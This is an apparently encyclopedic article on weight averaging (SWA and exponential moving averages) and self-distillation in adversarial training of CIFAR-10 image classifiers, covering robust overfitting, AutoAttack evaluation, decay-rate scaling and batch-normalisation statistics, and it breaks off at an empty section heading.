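# Weight averaging and self-distillation in adversarially robust training

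## Adversarial training and the late decline in robust accuracy

Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, the mean of a neural network's weights over many training steps. Self-distillation trains a network to match the class probabilities of a teacher with the same architecture, often an earlier or averaged copy of the network. Both techniques were developed outside research on adversarial robustness. Researchers began applying them to it in about 2020, after it became clear that image classifiers trained to withstand attacks become less robust on new images if training goes on too long.

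These attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, generates such inputs throughout training and fits the network to them with their correct labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs them within a stated limit.

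### The objective and the attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\epsilon$ the most that any pixel value may change, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, normally cross-entropy. The inner maximisation is an attack that keeps the weights fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images instead of the originals.

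Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network at reasonable cost, so the usual practice is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

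The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would increase the loss. Because the step uses only the sign, every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The clip then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Common choices are a step of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value that is 7 levels above the original and has a positive gradient would move to 9 above, and the clip returns it to 8. PGD-K denotes K such steps. After the last one, the optimiser updates the weights on the perturbed image and treats $\delta$ as a constant. A training step with PGD-10 therefore takes about eleven forward and backward passes where ordinary training takes one, so a wasted epoch (pass through the training set) wastes far more computation.

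Mądry and colleagues checked how much the attack depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Most experiments on the subject use the CIFAR-10 data set and a perturbation limit of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The network in these experiments is either a ResNet-18, which is a convolutional network with 18 layers, or a Wide ResNet, which has more channels in each layer. WRN-28-10, for instance, is a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, ten times the basic width and about 36 million weights.

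A common alternative to the plain objective comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into two parts: inputs that the network gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can push them across. The two can conflict. In a toy problem of theirs the labels alternate along a line in strips as narrow as the perturbation limit. A classifier that learns the strips perfectly makes no clean errors and fails on every attacked input, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both cases. Their method, TRADES, therefore gives each part its own term. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write the loss for several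 classes as

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction for the perturbed image departs from the prediction for the clean one, and is zero when they agree. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness and usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Only the first term uses the correct label, while the second uses the network's own prediction for the clean image as the reference for the perturbed one.

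### Why AutoAttack replaced weaker tests

PGD was also the standard test of trained networks for years, but it can badly overstate their robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to the fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss and reliance on one kind of attack. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat and its gradient rounds to zero in finite-precision arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if a misclassified image lies close by. Multiplying all the logits (the raw class scores from which the network computes its probabilities) by a large constant produces this effect without changing the network's decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 model, almost every gradient entry was zero, and dividing the logits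 by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings the user does not tune. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not change when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

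Croce and Hein applied this test to 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The drops were much smaller for adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES model fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Even a 3-point drop is as large as many of the improvements that later papers claim, so accuracy against PGD-20 should not be compared with accuracy against AutoAttack.

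### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people commonly train for as long as the compute budget allows, because test performance seldom suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that prolonged adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on the test set. Their main experiment repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues on a WRN-28-10, using PGD-10 at 8/255 for both training and testing. It ran for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, which was divided by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to a peak of 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate drop, then declined to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising during this decline, a pattern called robust overfitting.

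The decline appeared in every setting they tried. The table converts some of their error rates to accuracies. "Best" is the checkpoint (weights saved at one point in training) with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, and "last" is the average of the final five epochs. The perturbation limit is 8/255 except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255.

| Data set and method | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, at best robust checkpoint | Clean, last |
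|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet row should be read with some caution because Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released model, and its accuracy swung widely from epoch to epoch. The change is in the same direction as in the other rows.

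On CIFAR-10, the decline closely follows the first drop in the learning rate, but smoother schedules did not prevent it. They made robust accuracy change more gradually and gave a lower peak than the abrupt drop did. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training started at a lower learning rate, and the decline began before the first drop. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet raised peak robust accuracy to 58.2% and the final value to 51.2%, but left the gap between them almost as wide as before.

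Robust overfitting is a separate failure from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Catastrophic overfitting can be seen on the training images by using a stronger attack than the one used in training, whereas robust overfitting appears under the training attack and only on data outside the training set.

### Early stopping, and what it leaves unsolved

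Rice and colleagues recommended the old remedy of keeping the best checkpoint and discarding later ones. Choosing that checkpoint on the test set, as in the table, leaks test information. They therefore also held out 1,000 of the training images as a validation set for a ResNet-18. The checkpoint chosen this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set itself.

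Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Cutout, which masks a random patch of each image, finished at 51.2% robust accuracy, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, finished at 50.9%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, gave an average of 52.9% at the end, but accuracy fluctuated so much that the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. Only this combination of extra data and early stopping was clearly better than early stopping alone.

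The finding also changed how earlier progress looked. Zhang and colleagues had reported robust accuracy of about 57% for TRADES, against no more than about 47% for the earlier defences they compared, but their TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain adversarial training early, with the same architecture and the same PGD-20 test, it reached 57.7%, against the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Their conclusion that early stopping could match nearly all the recent algorithmic gains was somewhat too strong. Gowal and colleagues used early stopping for both methods and tested them with a combination of AutoAttack's methods and another strong attack, and TRADES came out ahead, 51.91% to 50.80%. Ten runs of the plain method varied by only about 0.23 points, so the remaining advantage is probably real, though far smaller than the ten points in the original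 comparison.

Early stopping works and takes little compute, but it is an unsatisfying solution. It requires a validation set, which leaves fewer images for training, and regular attacks on that set. The choice of checkpoint is only as reliable as the attack. Gowal and colleagues used MART, a method related to TRADES, to train one large network that scored 71.08% against PGD-20 and 60.63% against their stronger tests; a validation score from the weaker attack could easily favour the wrong checkpoint. The peak in robust accuracy can also be so brief that infrequent checks miss it.

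Stopping at the robust peak can also lower clean accuracy. In 8 of the 12 settings for which Rice and colleagues report both clean and robust accuracy, the final network was 0.2 to 1.4 points more accurate on clean images than the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, so no single checkpoint was best on both measures. In the other four, clean accuracy declined along with robust accuracy, and on ImageNet it declined a great deal.

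Training past the peak also wastes computation. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy peaked soon after the midpoint of a 200-epoch run, and the rest of the training made the network less robust. A schedule of the right length can avoid this waste. With single-step training, which takes less computation, and a learning rate that rises and then falls, a 50-epoch run ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about level with the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. The length needs careful tuning, though, because fewer epochs left the network undertrained and more brought the overfitting back.

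Longer training raises peak robust accuracy only up to a point. Gowal and colleagues varied the training length of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 without extra data, moving the learning-rate drops in proportion. Robust accuracy was 47.25% after 50 epochs, 49.89% after 100 and 50.80% after 200. Doubling the length to 400 epochs lowered it to 50.16%, a loss of 0.64 points. These figures include early stopping, so the loss is in the best checkpoint and is additional to any decline after the peak. The 400-epoch figure comes from the better of two runs, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but there is no sign that doubling the computation helped.

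### Soft labels and distillation

Early stopping changes which weights to keep. Another approach changes the targets that the network trains on. A dataset normally supplies hard labels, which put all the probability on one class. A soft label spreads it over several, and a trained network produces one every time it classifies an image. The softmax function turns the network's logits $z_i$ into probabilities, and a temperature $T$ controls how evenly it spreads them:

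$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

An image of a cat might have logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. At $T = 2$ they are about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. The order stays the same, but the softer probabilities give more weight to the information that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck, which a hard label of 1, 0 and 0 omits.

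Knowledge distillation uses such labels to train one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the version with a temperature, mainly to compress large models or groups of models into small ones. The student minimises a weighted sum of two cross-entropies. One is with the correct hard label at $T = 1$, and the other is with the teacher's soft label, with both networks at the same higher temperature. Because gradients from the soft part shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, they multiplied that part by $T^2$ to keep the balance steady when the temperature changes. After training, the student uses $T = 1$. In an early test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on hard labels without other regularisation. It made 74 when the soft labels of a larger network were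 added, close to the larger network's 67.

The teacher need not be larger than the student. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student of the same capacity can equal or even surpass its teacher, and self-distillation relies on this. It differs from the older "defensive distillation" of *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which used distillation itself as the defence and which stronger attacks later defeated. The work that followed Rice and colleagues adds soft labels to adversarial training. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies for robust overfitting beyond early stopping: distillation, to smooth the network's logits, and weight averaging, to smooth its weights.

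## How the weights are averaged

The running model is the one that the optimiser updates, and the averaged model is the mean of its past weights. In the basic form of the technique, the average has no influence on training. The attack targets the running model, the gradient changes it, and the average then moves slightly towards the new weights. At the end, researchers test and keep only the averaged model.

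Weight averaging dates back to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990, according to *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from one small batch of data, so its updates are noisy. Averaging the weights over many successive steps cancels some of this noise. Robustness research uses two versions, which differ in how much older weights count toward the average.

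### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) for ordinary training in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). They train conventionally, typically for about 75% of the usual number of epochs, then continue with a constant or cyclical learning rate. With a constant rate, they take a snapshot (a copy of the model's current weights) at the end of every epoch. With a cyclical rate, which falls steadily and then jumps back up, they take one each time the rate reaches its lowest point.

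Nobody has to store the snapshots separately. If $\theta$ is the running model, $\theta'$ the average and $n$ the number of snapshots already in it, each new snapshot changes the average to

$$\theta' \leftarrow \frac{n\,\theta' + \theta}{n+1}$$

After $N$ snapshots, each one has a weight of exactly $1/N$, however old it is. Inside an adversarial training loop the procedure looks like this:

```
n ← 0
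for each epoch e:
    for each batch (x, y):
        δ ← PGD-10 attack on the running model θ
        θ ← SGD update of θ on (x + δ, y)
    if e ≥ starting epoch:
        θ' ← (n·θ' + θ) / (n + 1)
        n ← n + 1
recompute batch-normalisation statistics for θ'
attack and evaluate θ'
```

The last line matters because adversarial examples are specific to a network. Perturbations computed against the running model would usually be weaker against the averaged model, so testing with them would overstate its robustness.

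The learning rate in the averaging phase is higher than a conventional schedule would use so late in training. A very low rate would barely change the weights, so the snapshots would be nearly identical. Izmailov and colleagues usually got the best results with a rate between the conventional schedule's highest and lowest. In an extreme case, they trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a fixed rate of 0.05. The individual snapshots stayed at about 65% clean accuracy because the steps were too large for the weights to settle. The average of the snapshots from epoch 140 onward reached 81.7%, slightly above the 80.8% of a conventional run. They still recommend starting from a network that has had most of its conventional training, since this converges faster and more stably.

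### Exponential moving averages

An exponential moving average (EMA) changes at every training step and lets old weights fade. Gowal and colleagues used this version in their study of adversarial training, with the update

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The decay rate $\tau$ is the fraction of the old average that survives each update, and is usually a little below 1. The loop differs from the SWA loop mainly in where the averaging takes place:

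```
θ' ← θ
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y):
        δ ← PGD-10 attack on the running model θ
        θ ← SGD update of θ on (x + δ, y)
        θ' ← τ·θ' + (1 − τ)·θ
    obtain batch-normalisation statistics for θ'
    attack θ' on validation images; keep the best θ' so far
```

Writing out successive updates shows how much each snapshot counts. The newest has weight $1-\tau$. One step later the update multiplies that contribution by $\tau$, after another step by $\tau$ again, and so on. A snapshot that is $k$ steps old therefore has weight

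$$(1-\tau)\,\tau^k$$

The coefficients of the snapshots from the last $n$ steps add up to $1-\tau^n$, and those of all older snapshots add up to $\tau^n$. A snapshot's share of the average shrinks gradually, and $1/(1-\tau)$ steps is a convenient measure of the averaging window. At $\tau = 0.999$ this is 1,000 steps.

How many epochs 1,000 steps covers depends on the batch size. With batches of 512, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about 98 steps, so the window covers roughly ten epochs. If the learning rate drops at the end of epoch 100, weights from before the drop still make up $0.999^{98}$, or about 91%, of the average one epoch later. After ten epochs their share is $0.999^{980}$, or about 38%, and it takes about 30 epochs to fall to 5%.

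This delay matters in adversarial training because robust accuracy tends to peak soon after the first learning-rate drop. When the running model reaches its peak, a slow average may still consist mainly of weights from before the drop. The overfitted weights that come later also enter the average slowly. An SWA average that starts at the drop contains no earlier weights, but it keeps every later epoch at equal weight. After 100 epochs, the last epoch has a weight of 1%, against about 9% in the EMA of this example.

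### Matching the decay rate to the batch size

For their final models, Gowal and colleagues give the decay rate as 0.995 "per 1024 examples", and when they trained with batches of 512 they used $\sqrt{0.995}$, or about 0.9975. The square root follows from applying the update twice. If the running model hardly changes between two steps, the result is

$$\tau\big(\tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta\big) + (1-\tau)\theta = \tau^2\theta' + (1-\tau^2)\theta$$

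Two updates at rate $\tau$ have the same effect as one update at $\tau^2$. Two batches of 512 contain as many images as one batch of 1,024, so the rate for the smaller batch must satisfy $\tau^2 = 0.995$.

In *How to Scale Your EMA*, Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023) later derived the general rule that when the batch size grows by a factor $\kappa$, $\tau$ becomes $\tau^\kappa$. The learning rate must also be scaled, which for SGD means multiplying it by $\kappa$. Their first derivation assumes, like the two-step calculation above, that gradients change slowly, and a second reaches the same rule under more realistic assumptions when the learning rate is small. Small differences in the decay rate add up over many steps. In a one-parameter test problem with a base rate of 0.9999, the rule gives about 0.9992 for a batch eight times as large. The average with that rate followed the original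 trajectory, while the one that stayed at 0.9999 clearly departed from it.

The table applies the rule to CIFAR-10, starting from 0.995 at a batch size of 1,024. The window is $1/(1-\tau)$ steps, converted to epochs.

| Batch size | Steps per epoch | Equivalent decay rate | Window at that rate | Window if τ stays at 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49 | 0.9950 | 4.1 epochs | 4.1 epochs |
| 512 | 98 | 0.9975 | 4.1 epochs | 2.0 epochs |
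| 256 | 196 | 0.9987 | 4.1 epochs | 1.0 epoch |
| 128 | 391 | 0.9994 | 4.1 epochs | 0.5 epochs |

A published decay rate is therefore of little use without the batch size. Copying 0.995 from a paper that used batches of 1,024 into code that uses batches of 128 shortens the averaging window from four epochs to half an epoch.

### One name for two procedures

Many robustness papers call an EMA "SWA" or "WA". Gowal and colleagues write "model weight averaging (WA)" and credit it to Izmailov and colleagues, although their formula is an EMA. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes SWA itself as an exponential running average, with a rate commonly set to 0.995. Izmailov and colleagues had presented SWA as an equal-weight average and an alternative to EMA. In their tests, EMA did about as well as conventional SGD.

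Confusing SWA with an EMA matters in practice because their settings are not interchangeable. The main choice in SWA is the starting epoch, while in an EMA it is the decay rate. The update formula or code is the safest guide to the method in a paper. Some papers, including that of Busbridge and colleagues, call the decay rate "momentum", which is unrelated to the optimiser's momentum.

### When to start, and which learning rate to use

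SWA has to start late because it weights all snapshots equally, so one from a poor early stage would count as much as the best one. An EMA can run from the first step, but with $\tau = 0.999$ and 98 steps per epoch, the random initial weights would still account for 91% of the average after one epoch. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, avoid this by using the smaller of the chosen rate and $(t+1)/(t+10)$ at time $t$. The rate is then 0.1 at the start and 0.91 at $t = 90$. Until it reaches the chosen value, the window is roughly one ninth of the training so far, so the initial weights soon disappear from the average.

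The benefit of averaging depends partly on the learning-rate schedule. As the rate approaches zero, the running model stops changing and the EMA becomes nearly identical to it. This probably explains why Izmailov and colleagues found so little benefit in combining an EMA with a decaying rate. Morales-Brotons and colleagues, who studied ordinary training, also used a decaying rate but kept the EMA from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. That epoch always fell within the first three quarters of the schedule, while the rate was still fairly high. With this early stopping, the EMA of their WRN-28-10 matched equal-weight averaging (SWA) on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracies of 82.72% and 82.71%, against 81.07% for the running model at the end of training.

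Most adversarial training still uses conventional learning-rate schedules, with an EMA of the weights added. When Gowal and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10, their final recipe divided the learning rate by ten halfway through training and again at three quarters. With extra unlabelled images, they preferred a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly.

### Batch normalisation

Most of the networks in these experiments use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network to a standard mean and spread. During training, each batch normalisation layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch and accumulates long-run estimates of both for use at test time. These estimates describe the activations of the model being trained. The averaged weights produce different activations, whose mean and standard deviation are not measured during training because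 no training step uses those weights.

Averaging the normalisation statistics along with the weights is only an approximation. For example, suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two independent inputs, each with variance 1. Its weights are 1 and 0.5 in one snapshot, and 1 and −0.5 in another. The output has variance 1.25 in both, so the averaged variance is also 1.25. But the averaged weights are 1 and 0, which give an output variance of 1. Normalising with 1.25 would therefore make the activations about 11% too small, and such errors can build up over many layers.

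Izmailov and colleagues solve the problem by running the training images through the averaged network once after training, without changing its weights, to recompute the statistics. A single extra pass takes little compute, but testing the average after every epoch would require many. Morales-Brotons and colleagues therefore keep a moving average of the running model's statistics during training and recompute them only at the end. They found that this shortcut limits how slow the average can be. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the EMAs with the longest windows failed during training, but recomputing the statistics after each epoch restored full performance, so the weights themselves were sound. Recomputation also improved accuracy at shorter windows. A poor result from a very slow EMA may therefore come from the statistics rather than the averaged weights.

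In adversarial training, the statistics can be recomputed on either clean or perturbed images. The network has trained on perturbed images, whose activations could well differ from those of clean ones. But the method in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the statistics after every epoch, and attacking the whole training set again each time would take a lot of computation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that clean images gave similar final results, and they offered no explanation. Clean images need only one forward pass each, while a PGD-10 attack would first require ten forward and backward passes per image.

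### Memory and time

Averaging requires keeping one more copy of the weights in memory. Morales-Brotons and colleagues put the size of this copy at about 90 megabytes for a ResNet-50, which has 23.7 million weights. Activations usually use far more memory than weights during training, and Izmailov and colleagues estimate that SWA increases memory use by around 10% even for large networks.

Each update of the average is a weighted sum of two sets of weights, which takes negligible computation compared with the forward and backward passes of a PGD-10 training step. Morales-Brotons and colleagues updated their EMA only every 16 steps and saw no difference in the results. The decay rate then applies to 16 steps at once, so the equivalent rate per step is its sixteenth root. They also kept five EMAs with different decay rates in a single run, which takes much less computation than training five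 times to find the best rate.

That saving is smaller in adversarial training, because choosing among the averages requires attacking each of them. Gowal and colleagues monitored robust accuracy with PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images. Running this check once per epoch adds about 7% to the computation of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10. Checking five averages would add about 37%, unless the checks were less frequent or used fewer images.

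### Feeding the average back into training

Hwang and colleagues came to weight averaging from ensembles, groups of networks that combine their predictions. An ensemble often generalises better than any of its members, but in adversarial training the attack must target either each member separately or the whole ensemble. If it targets each member, the resulting images are not the worst case for the ensemble, which is what an attacker will face. If it targets the ensemble, the images are too weak for the individual members. The members also all train on the same perturbed images, so they develop the same weaknesses and the ensemble loses the variety that made it useful. Hwang and colleagues call this the "dilemma of decoupling".

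Izmailov and colleagues showed that when snapshots of a model's weights lie close together, a network with their average weights makes nearly the same predictions as an ensemble of them. The average is a single network with the same architecture as the running model, so it can replace that model. Hwang and colleagues do this at the end of every epoch and continue training from the average. The attack in the next epoch therefore starts by targeting the averaged network itself, and the model it targets moves away from that average only as far as the weights change in one epoch.

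On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they start from epoch 100 of an ordinary adversarial run and continue for another 100 epochs, with a window of four epochs. They also raise the starting learning rate from 0.01 to 0.04. A cyclical rate, which Izmailov and colleagues had used to make the snapshots more varied, did worse than a constant one. They describe the result as an average over the last four epochs, but their pseudocode gives equal weights only for the first 1,564 steps. After that, each update keeps 1,563/1,564 of the old average. This is an EMA with a decay rate of about 0.9994 at a batch size of 128, and its window is almost the same as the one Gowal and colleagues used.

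They also resample the training data after each epoch. They attack the training set with the averaged network as the target and note which images it gets wrong. They then draw a new training set of the same size, with replacement, in which those images are three times as likely to appear. The table compares the full method with plain adversarial training, using the best checkpoint of each run.

| Data set and network | Clean, plain | Clean, full method | PGD-20, plain | PGD-20, full method |
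|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.91% | 83.85% | 52.76% | 58.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.01% | 87.98% | 56.23% | 60.57% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 51.17% | 55.08% | 25.64% | 28.27% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 57.77% | 59.84% | 28.62% | 31.07% |

Both measures improve in all four cases, but averaging accounts for only part of the gain. Against PGD-10, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 53.01% with plain training, 56.08% with averaging on the ordinary data, and 58.56% when the selection of difficult images was added, so the selection contributed nearly half of the gain. Drawing images at random lowered the score to 55.67%, which shows that the benefit came from favouring difficult images and not from the variety that resampling creates. The selection requires another attack on the whole training set, which would nearly double the computation per epoch if the same PGD-10 attack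 were used. Selecting images every fourth epoch gave 57.49%, and using the errors noted during training, which needs no extra attacks, gave 57.04%.

The remaining three points combine the effects of averaging, the higher learning rate and overwriting the running model. The overwriting may not contribute much. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried restarting the running model from its EMA in ordinary training and found no benefit, because noisy updates soon undid the improvement. Adversarial training could be different, since the restart also changes the target of the attack. Testing this would require comparing training with and without overwriting at the same learning rate.

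Hwang and colleagues also did not test with AutoAttack, the current standard, but with weaker attacks. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 only from 58.56% to 58.13%, and an attack without a perturbation limit reduced accuracy to zero. These checks make a crude failure of the attack unlikely. They do less to rule out that the extra emphasis on misclassified images inflated the measured robustness. MART also treats such images differently, and PGD-20 overstated the robustness of the large network trained with it by about ten points.

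## How much averaging gains, and when the average overfits too

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues measured the effect of weight averaging by comparing training runs that differed in nothing else, as part of a study of more than 150 adversarially trained networks. They knew of no earlier work on weight averaging and robustness, although Chen and colleagues were testing it at the same time. In a 2021 follow-up, some of the same researchers studied when averaging helps most and found that the averaged model can overfit too.

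### A controlled comparison on CIFAR-10

The baseline was plain adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 with PGD-10 at 8/255. In the first setting, the network trained only on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with batches of 128, or about 78,000 steps. In the second, half of each batch of 1,024 came from CIFAR-10 and half from a set of 500,000 web images from 80 Million Tiny Images, labeled by an ordinary classifier. These runs lasted 19,500 steps.

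Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for every variant. They kept the best checkpoint of each, judged by PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images, and then chose the network with the higher score. The final test, on all 10,000 test images, combined AutoAttack's two adaptive versions of PGD with MultiTargeted, which targets the wrong classes one at a time. This combination is about as strong as AutoAttack. On a network released by Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy was 53.38% under the combination and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

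Over ten runs, the baseline's robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41 ± 0.25% with the extra images. The table shows the effect of adding an EMA with different decay rates, which determine the averaging window.

| Decay rate τ | Window | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 50.46% | 58.12% |
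| 0.9625 | 27 steps | 50.53% | 58.23% |
| 0.975 | 40 steps | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.9875 | 80 steps | 51.45% | 58.33% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.9925 | 133 steps | 51.44% | 58.74% |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 steps | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 52.21% | 57.16% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, averaging over 40 steps or fewer, about a tenth of an epoch, gave no useful gain. Every longer average beat the baseline, and the three longest gained between 1.3 and 1.5 points. Gowal and colleagues report a gain of 1.41 points at a decay rate of 0.999, about six times the spread between runs. The comparison slightly favours the averaged networks, because each was the better of two while the baseline figure covers ten ordinary runs, but picking the better of two adds only about 0.13 points on average. It is also reassuring that three neighbouring decay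 rates gave almost the same result.

The gain with extra images is less certain. The reported gain of 0.73 points comes from the best of nine decay rates. The neighboring rates gave +0.33 and −0.22, so some of that gain is probably luck. The longest average finished 1.25 points below the baseline. This may be because these runs had only a quarter as many steps, so a window of 1,000 steps covered about 5% of the training instead of 1.3%.

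These gains look small, as do most others in the same study. Replacing the plain loss with TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.11 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.04 with extra images. TRADES also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.85% to 82.74%, while averaging at 0.999 left it at 84.62%, a change well within the baseline's spread of 1.20 points. A WRN-34-20, which has about five times as many weights, gained 2.11 points over the WRN-28-10. Averaging gained about two thirds as much as the larger network, with almost no extra computation.

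### A longer peak and a faster start

In these experiments, the running model's robust accuracy peaked shortly after the second learning-rate drop, at epoch 150, and soon fell. The averaged model's robust accuracy peaked higher and stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this longer peak may account for part of the gain, since early stopping can miss a short one.

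The size of the validation set makes this plausible. A robust accuracy near 50%, measured on 1,024 images, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing checkpoints on the same images removes some of that noise, but a difference of half a point is still hard to detect. Choosing a checkpoint a few epochs too early or too late hurts accuracy when the peak is short, but hardly matters when accuracy stays level for 25 epochs. The experiment does not separate the two effects, so some of the 1.41 points may come from better checkpoint selection and the rest from better weights.

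Averaging also helped early in training. The averaged model quickly reached about 50% robust accuracy against PGD-40, while the learning rate was still at its highest. Gowal and colleagues therefore proposed combining averaging with forms of adversarial training that need less compute, such as single-step training, which is short. The 50% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table, because PGD-40 is a weaker test. The fully trained baseline had 53.87% robust accuracy against PGD-40 with a margin loss, about three points more than against the combined attacks.

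### The averaged model overfits more slowly

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues tracked the averaged model through whole training runs in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021). They found that its robust accuracy also declined after the learning-rate drop, but more slowly than the running model's.

This happens because an EMA gives old weights less and less influence. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with the TRADES loss, a batch size of 512 and an EMA decay rate of 0.999, which gives an averaging window of about ten epochs. They divided the learning rate by ten once, two thirds of the way through, with about 133 epochs left. By the end of the run, the robust weights from just after the drop have almost vanished from the average, replaced by overfitted ones. This kind of averaging only delays robust overfitting, so it still needs early stopping.

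Averaging must do more than delay overfitting, because it also helps when there is no overfitting to delay. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this by adding the same 500,000 extra images. The running model then kept its robust accuracy after the learning-rate drop, and the averaged model was still more robust.

One hypothesis is that averaging helps more when robust accuracy stays the same from one snapshot to the next. An average of weights behaves somewhat like an ensemble, so it should work best when its snapshots are about equally good but make different mistakes. If robust accuracy is falling, each new snapshot added to the average is worse than the last.

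### Data augmentation with and without averaging

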